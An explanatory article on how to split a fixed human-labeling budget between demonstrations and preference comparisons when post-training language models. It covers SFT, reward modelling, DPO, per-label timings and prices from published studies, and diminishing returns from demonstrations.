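# Demonstrations or preference comparisons: how to spend a fixed labeling budget when training language models

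## The two kinds of label and the budget problem

A large language model begins as a base model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A base model continues text and may not answer a request, so developers train it further, and much of that training has used labels that people are paid to produce. The two main kinds are demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is an answer that a person writes to a prompt for the model to imitate. A comparison, also called a preference label, is a person's judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many of each to buy, and it is useful to treat this as a choice of which kind to spend the next dollar on.

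The same prompt can have both a demonstration and a preference comparison. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) includes a Reddit post by a 20-year-old man who wants tips for his first real date the next day. He is nervous, and the two of them will cycle half an hour to the beach. The task is to summarize the post. The demonstration is the man's own summary, which opens "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified." The paper also shows two summaries written by models. One mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago and includes his questions about what to bring and what to do. The other mentions the first-ever date, the cycling, his nerves and his request for tips. To compare them, a labeler reads the post and both summaries and picks one, say the second, and the label records only that choice.

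The man's own summary is not very good. He had a girlfriend for three years but never went on a date with her, and a reader would hardly guess that from what he wrote. A model that imitates him will write summaries with the same flaw.

### Training on demonstrations

Researchers call the model being trained a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for anything that maps a situation to an action. Here the situation is a prompt $x$, the action is an answer $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces $y$ given $x$.

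Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises that probability for the demonstrated answers. It does so by minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\log \pi(y \mid x),$$

an average over the set $D$ of demonstrations. The model writes one token at a time, so $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is a sum with one term per token. A token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. A token to which it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training shifts the model's weights until the tokens that people wrote stop being surprising.

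This makes a demonstration a dense label, with a training signal at every token. But Stiennon and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't distinguish an important error, such as a made-up fact, from the choice of one synonym over another, and that it pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones.

### Training on comparisons

A comparison supplies no target text to copy. The older route therefore turns comparisons into a score. Developers take the SFT model, remove the layer that outputs token probabilities and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. This is the reward model. To fit it they assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired choices:

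$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A score gap of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. With $y_w$ for the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ for the other, the reward model's loss is

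$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted choice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this shift also leaves the best policy unchanged. In practice, this means a preference label doesn't show whether the annotator chose between two good answers or two bad ones.

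Reinforcement learning then trains the policy against the score. The loop draws a prompt, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, PPO) makes high-scoring answers likelier. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi}\; r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

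The second term penalizes the policy $\pi$ for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the SFT model from which training started. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures this drift as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. If the penalty is too weak, the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall, which is called overoptimization.

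The loop needs no new human labels. Once the reward model has been trained on a fixed set of comparisons, it can grade any number of new answers, which is much of the case for buying comparisons. The loop does require computing time. Stiennon and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. The derivation is short. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective is

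$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over all possible answers. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

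$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

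DPO still needs a sensible reference model. "Direct Preference Optimization" uses the SFT model if one is available and otherwise first runs supervised training on the preferred answers. Applying DPO straight to a base model risks a poor result, known as the cold-start problem.

### Where the two-stage pipeline came from

Training on preference comparisons began outside language. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by showing people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asking which was better. They fitted a reward function to the choices with the Bradley-Terry formula and trained the agent on it, collecting new choices as the agent improved. They deliberately used no demonstrations because they wanted a method for tasks in which a person can recognize the right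 behavior but not perform it, such as steering a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined the two kinds of label in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, and their agents beat pure imitation in seven of nine games.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the combination of demonstrations and comparisons to text. Their demonstrations cost them nothing because Reddit users had already summarized their own posts. After filtering, the dataset held 123,169 posts with summaries. They paid hired labelers for 64,832 comparisons.

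OpenAI then applied the recipe to general requests with InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A team of about 40 contractors wrote answers and ranked model outputs. The training data held 12,725 prompts with demonstrations, 33,207 prompts with rankings, and 31,144 prompts for reinforcement learning that had no human labels. The researchers sometimes built several demonstration prompts from one instruction by varying the worked examples, so there were fewer than 12,725 distinct instructions. Each ranking covered between 4 and 9 answers. Ranking $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons, and the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. Those pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model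 overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they instead treated all pairs from one prompt as a unit.

The recipe has since changed. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose post-training has three stages: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of, say, a math answer or a piece of code supplies the score. People wrote much less of the data. The SFT set for the reasoning models includes synthetic examples with long traces of reasoning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the DPO data consists of 125,000 pairs in which a fixed heuristic decides which answer counts as better, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 pairs of multi-turn conversations. No person chose between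 the answers in the first two groups.

Developers still use human comparisons. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) has a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with data that include HelpSteer3 and a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. The judge in that stage is a language model trained on preference data, and it compares every pair of answers that the policy writes for a prompt. Some expert labor now goes into building tasks instead. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks a standard stage of post-training, and reports training on five task collections that experts built for the data vendor Surge AI. A developer can therefore also spend the next dollar on a task with a grader attached, or on a model's judgment in place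 of a person's. The developer still has to choose between demonstrations and comparisons when they want human judgment and no program can check the answer.

### The budget

Stiennon and colleagues ran into the allocation problem. The obvious control for their experiment was a model trained on an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, but they did not collect those demonstrations because their data collection was already too expensive.

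Let $n_D$ be the number of demonstrations, $n_C$ the number of comparisons, and $p_D$ and $p_C$ their prices. The total budget is

$$B = p_D\, n_D + p_C\, n_C.$$

The cost ratio $c = p_D / p_C$ is the price of one demonstration divided by the price of one comparison. The SFT share is the fraction of the budget that goes to demonstrations, measured in either dollars or labels. Suppose, with invented prices, that a demonstration costs 10 dollars and a comparison 2, so that $c = 5$. A developer who splits 10,000 dollars evenly gets 500 demonstrations and 2,500 comparisons, so the SFT share is 50% in dollars and about 17% in labels. The share in labels also depends on what counts as one label. InstructGPT's was 28% if each ranked prompt counts as one, and between 1% and 6% if each pair of ranked responses does.

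Write $Q(n_D, n_C)$ for the quality of the finished model, by whatever measure the developer trusts. If the best split contains some of each label, the last dollar brings the same gain on both sides:

$$\frac{1}{p_D}\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial n_D} = \frac{1}{p_C}\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial n_C}.$$

At the best split of the budget, one more demonstration improves the model as much as $c$ more comparisons would. If it improves the model by more, money should move toward demonstrations. How much a comparison helps also depends on the demonstrations already used, since it may improve the model little before any demonstrations and a good deal after a few hundred.

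Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) study this problem directly in *Balancing the Budget*, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples and simulated cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. They assume that prompts already exist and that both methods need equal engineering labor, and they use models under 10 billion parameters to keep computing costs small relative to labeling costs. They chose DPO over a full reinforcement learning loop partly to keep the effort of the two methods comparable. These simplifications are reasonable for a first experiment, but a developer who plans hundreds of GPU-days of reinforcement learning would also have to count computing costs, which the equation leaves out.

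The best way to split the budget depends on four quantities. The first is price, and only the price ratio $c$ matters when choosing which kind of label to buy next. The second is the information in each label, which is harder to measure. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, while a written answer carries far more, though much of it concerns unimportant details of wording. The third is how quickly returns diminish. They diminish for both kinds of label, and if they do so at different rates, the best split for 1,000 dollars differs from the best split for 100,000. The fourth is the risk of exploitation that comes with comparisons. The policy trains against an estimate of what raters prefer, and the more it trains, the more it exploits errors in that estimate or in the raters' judgments.

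## What each label costs

Developers often pay labelers by the hour, so the price of a label depends on how long it takes to produce. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports these times in unusual detail. The team, at OpenAI, trained GPT-3 models to summarize novels by cutting each book into passages, summarizing the passages and then summarizing the summaries. The same labelers wrote demonstrations and compared the models' summaries, so differences in wage or skill don't distort the timings.

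### Reading time

A labeler took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary of it and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. The labeler has to read the passage first in either case, so a demonstration takes 6.5 minutes and a lone comparison takes 4. A demonstration therefore costs only about 1.6 times as much as a lone comparison.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless report that comparisons were over three times as fast to collect, because they asked for three comparisons on each passage. The labeler reads once and judges three times, which takes 2.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 7.0 minutes, or about 2.3 minutes per comparison. The measured time was lower, at 1.8 minutes. They think this may be because the three comparisons usually covered every pairing of the same three summaries, so the labeler had less to read.

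| Label | Minutes each | Labels from 1,000 hours | Passages covered | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 6.5 | 9,200 | 9,200 | – |
| Lone comparison | 4.0 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 1.6 |
| Three comparisons per passage, calculated | 2.3 | 25,700 | 8,600 | 2.8 |
| Three comparisons per passage, measured | 1.8 | 33,300 | 11,100 | 3.6 |

If the same people do both jobs at the same wage, and $k$ comparisons share one reading, the cost ratio is

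$$c = \frac{t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{write}}}{t_{\text{read}}/k + t_{\text{judge}}}.$$

With the book timings, $c$ rises from 1.6 at $k=1$ to 2.8 at $k=3$. It can't exceed 4.3, no matter how many comparisons the developer takes from one passage, because each comparison still takes 1.5 minutes to judge.

Each comparison in a group also provides a little less information than a separate one. Three pairings of three summaries can only reveal which of six possible orders the labeler prefers, so together they carry at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits, while three separate comparisons could carry 3. All three pairings also concern the same passage, so 1,000 hours of grouped comparisons cover about as many passages as 1,000 hours of demonstrations, as the table shows. In the higher layers of the book task, where labelers summarized summaries, a demonstration and a set of three comparisons each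 took 10 to 15 minutes. Comparisons therefore have a threefold advantage only if each pair counts as a label, because the two kinds of label take about the same time per prompt. InstructGPT's trouble with overlapping pairs is another reason to be careful about counting them as separate labels.

In theory, labelers could also save reading time on demonstrations by writing several summaries of the same passage. With three per passage, each summary would take 4.8 minutes, and the cost ratio against grouped comparisons would fall to about 2.1. Wu and colleagues briefly tried this by asking for summaries of different lengths, but gave it up because the summaries came out too similar. Comparisons have less of this problem because the model can write as many different summaries as the developer wants.

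Once a labeler has read everything, some further information takes little extra time to collect. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers and 455 seconds, only 9% longer, to choose and also mark the parts they liked and disliked. Each disliked part was used to create an additional synthetic pair, so one sitting produced about 10 pairs instead of 1. The paper calculates that this cut the time per pair more than ninefold, but a person chose between the answers in only one of those pairs. Spoken explanations take much longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took about 56 seconds to make a judgment, excluding long pauses, and nearly 5 minutes more to talk through their reasons. A comparison with a spoken explanation therefore takes about as long as a demonstration in the book task.

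### Published prices

Raghavendra and colleagues point out that developers of leading models usually don't disclose what they pay for annotation. Research on labeling budgets therefore relies on a few public cost figures, which are less reliable than they seem.

*Dynabench* (2021), a paper about a platform for building test sets, gives costs of 50 cents, 64 cents and about 1 dollar per example for three natural language inference datasets. The people who built the datasets supplied these figures in personal communications. For each example, a worker typically writes one sentence that follows from a given sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The cost includes checking the example. Writing one such sentence is much less work than writing a full answer to a user's request, so a demonstration probably costs more.

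The usual figure for a comparison is 67 cents, an estimate from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). The paper multiplies 304 words of text by a rate of 11 cents per 50 words, and leaves out the cost of training annotators and any premium for expertise. A per-word rate includes the cost of a full reading in every comparison, so it can't reflect the saving from making several comparisons on one text.

Raghavendra and colleagues combine the two figures into a human cost ratio of demonstrations to comparisons between 2:1 and 1:1. Dividing the figures gives 1.5:1 to 0.75:1, and at the low end a demonstration would be cheaper than a comparison. Neither range is much use for setting a real budget, because the ratio compares the price of a sentence with the price of reading a Reddit post and two summaries. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small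 to Large LLMs*, use 50 cents to 1 dollar for human annotation in general to show that labels cost far more than computing time. Training costs 0.03 cents per example or less for models of up to 8 billion parameters, so even a large error in the label price wouldn't change that conclusion.

The third figure, 1.30 dollars, comes from actual payments to crowdworkers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic hired crowdworkers to provoke an AI assistant into harmful replies. They cost at least 60,000 dollars and produced 38,961 conversations. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) divides that sum by the number of conversations, gets 1.30 to 1.55 dollars depending on which count of the dataset it uses, and adopts the lower value as the price of a human preference sample. But a conversation can contain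 several comparisons. In each turn, the worker wrote a message, saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and a conversation usually lasted one to four turns. A four-turn conversation therefore contains four comparisons at 33 to 39 cents each, and that price also covers the messages the worker wrote.

More recent prices for comparisons vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates 10 to 70 cents per pair, with each pair taking 10 seconds to 5 minutes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the 2026 price at around 1 dollar or more per prompt, and sometimes above 10 dollars. Much of the variation comes from differences in labeling time and wages. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports crowd wages of 7.02 to 9.09 dollars an hour. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), on labeling hate speech, paid 9 pounds (about 12 dollars) an hour through the recruitment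 site Prolific, whose fee added another third. At that wage, a 56-second judgment costs about 19 cents, or 25 with the fee.

Skilled labor costs more, and public rates for it are harder to find. In *Generative UI* (2026), freelance web designers earned 100 to 130 dollars for each website, which took them around 3 to 5 hours, or between 20 and 43 dollars an hour. Each website is in effect an expensive demonstration. Ganguli and colleagues paid 20 dollars an hour to contractors they found on Upwork. Wu and colleagues don't report the wage they paid, but at 20 dollars an hour their demonstrations would have cost 2.17 dollars each, a lone comparison 1.33 dollars and a grouped one 78 cents. For a developer who needs short written answers, these are probably better planning figures than 50 cents and 67 cents, because the demonstration and comparison prices come from the same workers doing the same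 task.

### When the gap closes

Under the cost-ratio formula, comparisons can lose their price advantage in two ways. One is that reading takes up nearly all of the labeler's time. Wu and colleagues found that labelers needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and a little over 1 hour to write a summary of it. A single comparison of two whole-book summaries would save at most the writing time, so the cost ratio would be below 1.1. Having the labeler read the book once and then make several comparisons would restore the advantage, and this matters far more for books than for short passages.

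Judging answers can take nearly as long as writing one. In OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), a model answers questions by searching the web and citing the pages it finds. Labelers took about 15 minutes to write a demonstration, which required finding sources, and about 10 minutes to compare two answers, because they had to check the claims in both. At $20 an hour, a demonstration would cost $5.00 and a comparison $3.33.

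The best recent evidence suggests that comparisons can be much cheaper than demonstrations even for expert work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and asked other professionals to compare the results blind. For the published subset of tasks, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives average times of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to grade it. The ratio, 3.7, is higher than for book passages. At an assumed wage of 50 dollars an hour, a demonstration would cost 337 dollars and a comparison 91. The graders also wrote detailed justifications, so a bare choice might have cost less.

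How long a comparison takes depends on how much of the work the judge has to redo. An accountant can spot a missing schedule in a tax file much faster than she can prepare the file, but a mathematician who wants to know which of two long proofs is correct may have to work through every step of both. A comparison may also be quick because the judge skipped the checking. *Counting the Bandages* objects that the time savings claimed for GDPval assume perfect review, and the professionals in GDPval agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

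Wage differences can also make the cost ratio between demonstrations and comparisons differ from the time ratio. If only a specialist can write the answer but a lower-paid worker can judge it reliably, comparisons cost less relative to demonstrations than they would if both workers earned the same wage. GDPval used graders from the same occupations as the people who did the tasks, so it provides no evidence that developers can save money this way on professional work.

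### Costs that the timings leave out

Labelers disagree, so a developer may pay for several opinions on the same pair. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a price of 6.3 yuan per pair, a bit under 90 US cents at the time, with three annotators on each. We can use agreement rates to estimate roughly how much accuracy the extra opinions add. WebGPT's labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If every pair has a right answer and labelers err independently, each labeler is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of three about 93% of the time.

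A majority verdict from three votes costs three times as much as a single vote but, under the same assumptions, carries only about 0.64 bits instead of 0.36. Three single votes on three different pairs carry 1.09 bits, so for training data the next dollar is usually better spent on a new pair than on a repeat vote. The case for repeats is stronger for test sets, and GDPval used three graders per sample. A second labeler also has to read the text again, which cancels much of the saving from shared reading. With the book timings, three votes on each grouped comparison take 7.0 minutes, more than an unreviewed demonstration. But demonstrations need checking too. Wu and colleagues often had another labeler give detailed feedback on finished work, and a reviewer who reads the passage afresh brings the total time for a demonstration to at least 9 minutes.

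How often labelers disagree depends on the task and on when the developer buys the labels. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers each judged 50 pairs per task and agreed on 80% of them for helpfulness but only 60% for summarization, where guessing would give about 50%. The samples are small, but by the same calculation, a single vote is right only 72% of the time at 60% agreement. Wu and colleagues found that labelers agreed less when the text they worked from was less coherent. In the upper layers of the book task, models wrote that text. Comparisons bought while those models were still poor took as much paid time but carried less information.

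Comparisons also become less useful as training changes the policy. Each one records a choice between two answers from a particular version of the policy, and later versions stop producing answers like those. Wu and colleagues therefore went back to their labelers repeatedly for comparisons of outputs from their current best policy. They kept the old comparisons in the training data, so these were presumably still useful, but nobody measured how useful. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators watched pairs of videos of a robot folding shorts and chose their own criteria for comparing them. Early on they mostly judged the overall quality of the fold, but as the robot improved, they paid more attention to wrinkles and final alignment. Early labels that only separate bad folds from worse ones are little help in training the robot to avoid wrinkles.

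Refreshing the comparisons takes time as well as money. The Skywork team, with fewer than 20 annotators, produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. At that rate, a new set of 25,000 would take roughly 8 to 13 weeks. A human-written summary of a passage from a novel, by contrast, remains good even when the policy changes. The exception is again the upper layers of the book task, where labelers worked from text written by models that were later replaced.

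Some costs depend on the number of labelers rather than the number of labels. The WebGPT team gave candidates a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed around 100 comparisons and had every labeler do the same ones, to see how often they agreed. At 10 minutes per comparison, that is about 17 hours of paid work per labeler, which is a reason to employ few people and keep them. WebGPT's top five contractors supplied around half of the data. Other expenses can exceed the labelers' pay. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering, model training and inference raised the cost of their dataset at least tenfold. Skipping quality control is risky because later cleaning may not repair the data. Banerjee and colleagues found that models trained on one widely used source of human preferences were much worse than models trained on another, even after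 they removed duplicates and restricted the topics.

Contractors can also have a chatbot write their demonstrations. The developer then pays human rates for text that a model could have supplied, and may unknowingly train one model to imitate another. *Generative UI* explicitly let its web designers use AI tools, and some disclosed that they had, but voluntary disclosure doesn't show how many others did. A developer who forbids AI tools needs another way to detect their use. Reviewing the finished work is a poor test because a good chatbot answer will pass. Hourly pay, which the WebGPT team used, at least removes the reward for finishing more tasks per hour. Logging may also help. *PERSONAJUDGE* recorded evaluators' actions in the labeling interface at no extra cost per item, and similar records could flag a long answer that appears in a single paste, though a contractor could avoid this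 by retyping the text. Contractors can also use a chatbot to make comparisons, which leaves even less evidence because they submit only a choice between two answers.

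## What demonstrations teach and where their value levels off

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration can carry hundreds. For example, if the base model gave each token of an answer a probability of one half (an invented figure), each token would carry one bit, since $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$, and a 300-token answer would carry 300 bits.

A demonstration can also show the model something it would almost never write, whereas labelers can only compare answers that a model has produced. Suppose a base model uses the required format in one answer out of 10,000. A developer who samples two answers per prompt would pay for about 5,000 comparisons before a labeler saw the format once, while a single demonstration contains it.

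Very few demonstrations can be enough for this. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 demonstrations. An early version often ignored instructions about structure. Asked for a coffee shop's marketing plan with five named parts, it wrote an executive summary and then listed sections of its own choosing. After the researchers added six demonstrations with formatting constraints, none of them a marketing plan, the model wrote all five parts. Adding thirty example dialogues similarly improved its conversation. By the researchers' own grading of ten test chats, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

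### Are a thousand examples enough?

Zhou and colleagues explain these results with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of demonstrations should be enough to teach the format, and the rest of the budget should be spent on something else.

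"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" trained a language model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The researchers took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit fiction forum, filtering or hand-picking them for quality, wrote 200 answers themselves, and adapted 50 examples from an existing dataset. Crowdworkers then compared the model's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. The model also beat a version of LLaMA trained on 52,000 machine-generated examples.

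The most direct evidence on diminishing returns comes from a smaller experiment in which Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers and had ChatGPT rate its responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Increasing the data 16-fold did not improve the ratings. Removing the quality filter, with the number of examples fixed at 2,000, lowered them by about half a point. On this evidence, a developer should pay for better demonstrations before paying for more of them, though a single helpfulness rating could easily fail to reflect gains in reasoning or factual accuracy.

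Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the claim on tasks with more objective scores. (Raghavendra later led *Balancing the Budget*.) They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 demonstrations, or until a dataset ran out. The tasks were grade-school math, coding, following instructions with explicit constraints, and "multihop" questions that require two facts in sequence, such as which government post a certain film's lead actress held. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of demonstrations $D$ roughly as a power law:

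$$P = a\,D^{1/b}, \qquad \frac{dP}{dD} = \frac{P}{b\,D}.$$

When $b$ is large, each doubling brings a small gain. The second formula gives the value of one more demonstration, which is almost inversely proportional to the number already bought. The table uses the published coefficients for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 and an invented price of 2 dollars per demonstration.

| Task and training data | $b$ | Relative gain from doubling the data | Fitted score at 1,000 | Cost of one more point after 100 | Cost of one more point after 1,000 |
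|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 7.7 | 9.5% | 48 | $40 | $320 |
| Multihop questions | 7.8 | 9.3% | 28 | $70 | $550 |
| Instructions, Conifer dataset | 11.9 | 6.0% | 56 | $50 | $430 |
| Instructions, Dolly dataset | 21.1 | 3.3% | 43 | $110 | $980 |
| Coding | 23.4 | 3.0% | 36 | $140 | $1,290 |

These figures are rough. The math curve gives 48% at 1,000 examples, close to the 46.5% that Raghavendra and colleagues report for a model trained on that many, but the multihop curve gives 28% and they report 36%. The multihop test has only 100 questions. The curves also can't continue indefinitely, since the math curve would reach 100% at about 280,000 examples.

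Even so, the table makes the two papers look less opposed. Scores keep rising with more demonstrations, but gaining a point of math accuracy takes about seven times as many additional demonstrations after 1,000 as after 100, and for coding the curve is nearly flat. The two rows for instructions, Conifer and Dolly, use the same test. Conifer contains prompts with many constraints, like those in the test, while Dolly's prompts are simpler and its answers weaker. A thousand Conifer examples produce a higher score than a thousand from Dolly, and further improvement also takes fewer additional examples. This supports the advice in *LIMA* to spend on quality first.

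A better base model can help more than either. In a separate fit for math, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 reaches 53% after 100 demonstrations, while the 8-billion-parameter model reaches 47% after 1,000.

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained the smaller Llama-3 on the LIMA examples and compared it with the same base model trained on 1,000 math demonstrations. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the math problems, and the math-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from *LIMA*, chose the LIMA-trained model's answers 84% of the time and the math-trained model's less than 1% of the time. The judge evidently favored a conversational style, even when the answer was wrong. Such win rates are therefore weak evidence that 1,000 examples are enough for anything beyond conversation.

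To find out what the later demonstrations were teaching, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the model's errors. Formatting errors fell sharply over the first 100 examples and then leveled off, while reasoning errors kept falling. They also report that total errors track reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors. This result is less convincing than the leveling off of formatting errors, because the correlations rest on very few points (a base model and three levels of training) and are nearly the same for math.

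More recent work has tried to settle what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides were using "knowledge" and "capabilities" differently. They propose to measure the length of the shortest program that reaches score $\delta$ on a task $T$ when it has access to a model's weights $\theta$:

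$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

A program that adapts a model to a task can contain compressed training examples, a small set of changed weights or a prompt. If a short program is enough, the model already had most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that works, so researchers looked for short programs and treated their lengths as upper bounds. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to perform strongly on some tasks. For comparison, the 1,000 answers in *LIMA* contain roughly 685,000 tokens, which would come to 86 kilobytes at one bit each.

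But Vergara-Browne and colleagues typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to get the best scores from a model that had only been pretrained. At one bit per token, a megabyte corresponds to about 12,000 answers of the average length in *LIMA*, and a gigabyte to about 12 million. Shorter programs may exist, so these aren't estimates of how many demonstrations a developer needs. Still, they show how both sides could be right, since decent performance takes little information and the last few points can take thousands of times more.

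Developers can also gain the last few points without more demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) finds that a minimal set of demonstrations, which taught only the form of an answer, prepared a model well enough for reinforcement learning, during which its reasoning improved. The experiment used a model with 1 billion parameters and problems with checkable answers. The result is still a reason to doubt that the steep part of the math curve always justifies more written solutions, since a program that checks answers may be cheaper.

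How quickly returns fall also depends on the model and data. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* and found that some pairings of training data and task helped every base model, while others helped only some. A dataset's perplexity, a measure of how surprising its text is to a model, often predicted the dataset's benefit better than its similarity to the test did. A developer can measure perplexity on a small pilot batch before paying for the rest.

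### The imitation ceiling

The returns in the last section came from bringing a model up to the standard of its demonstrations. The loss gives it no reason to go further. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this for an idealized case. Suppose $k$ writers each answer an equal, random share of the prompts, and let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that writer $i$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. With unlimited data, the model that minimizes the SFT loss is the average of the writers, $\hat f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$. Expected quality $R$ is linear in these probabilities, so

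$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i).$$

A model trained on demonstrations is as good as the average person who wrote them and can't beat the best one. Past a certain point, more demonstrations from the same people only make the model match their average more closely. Improving it further with demonstrations means hiring better writers, who cost more and may not exist for the hardest tasks.

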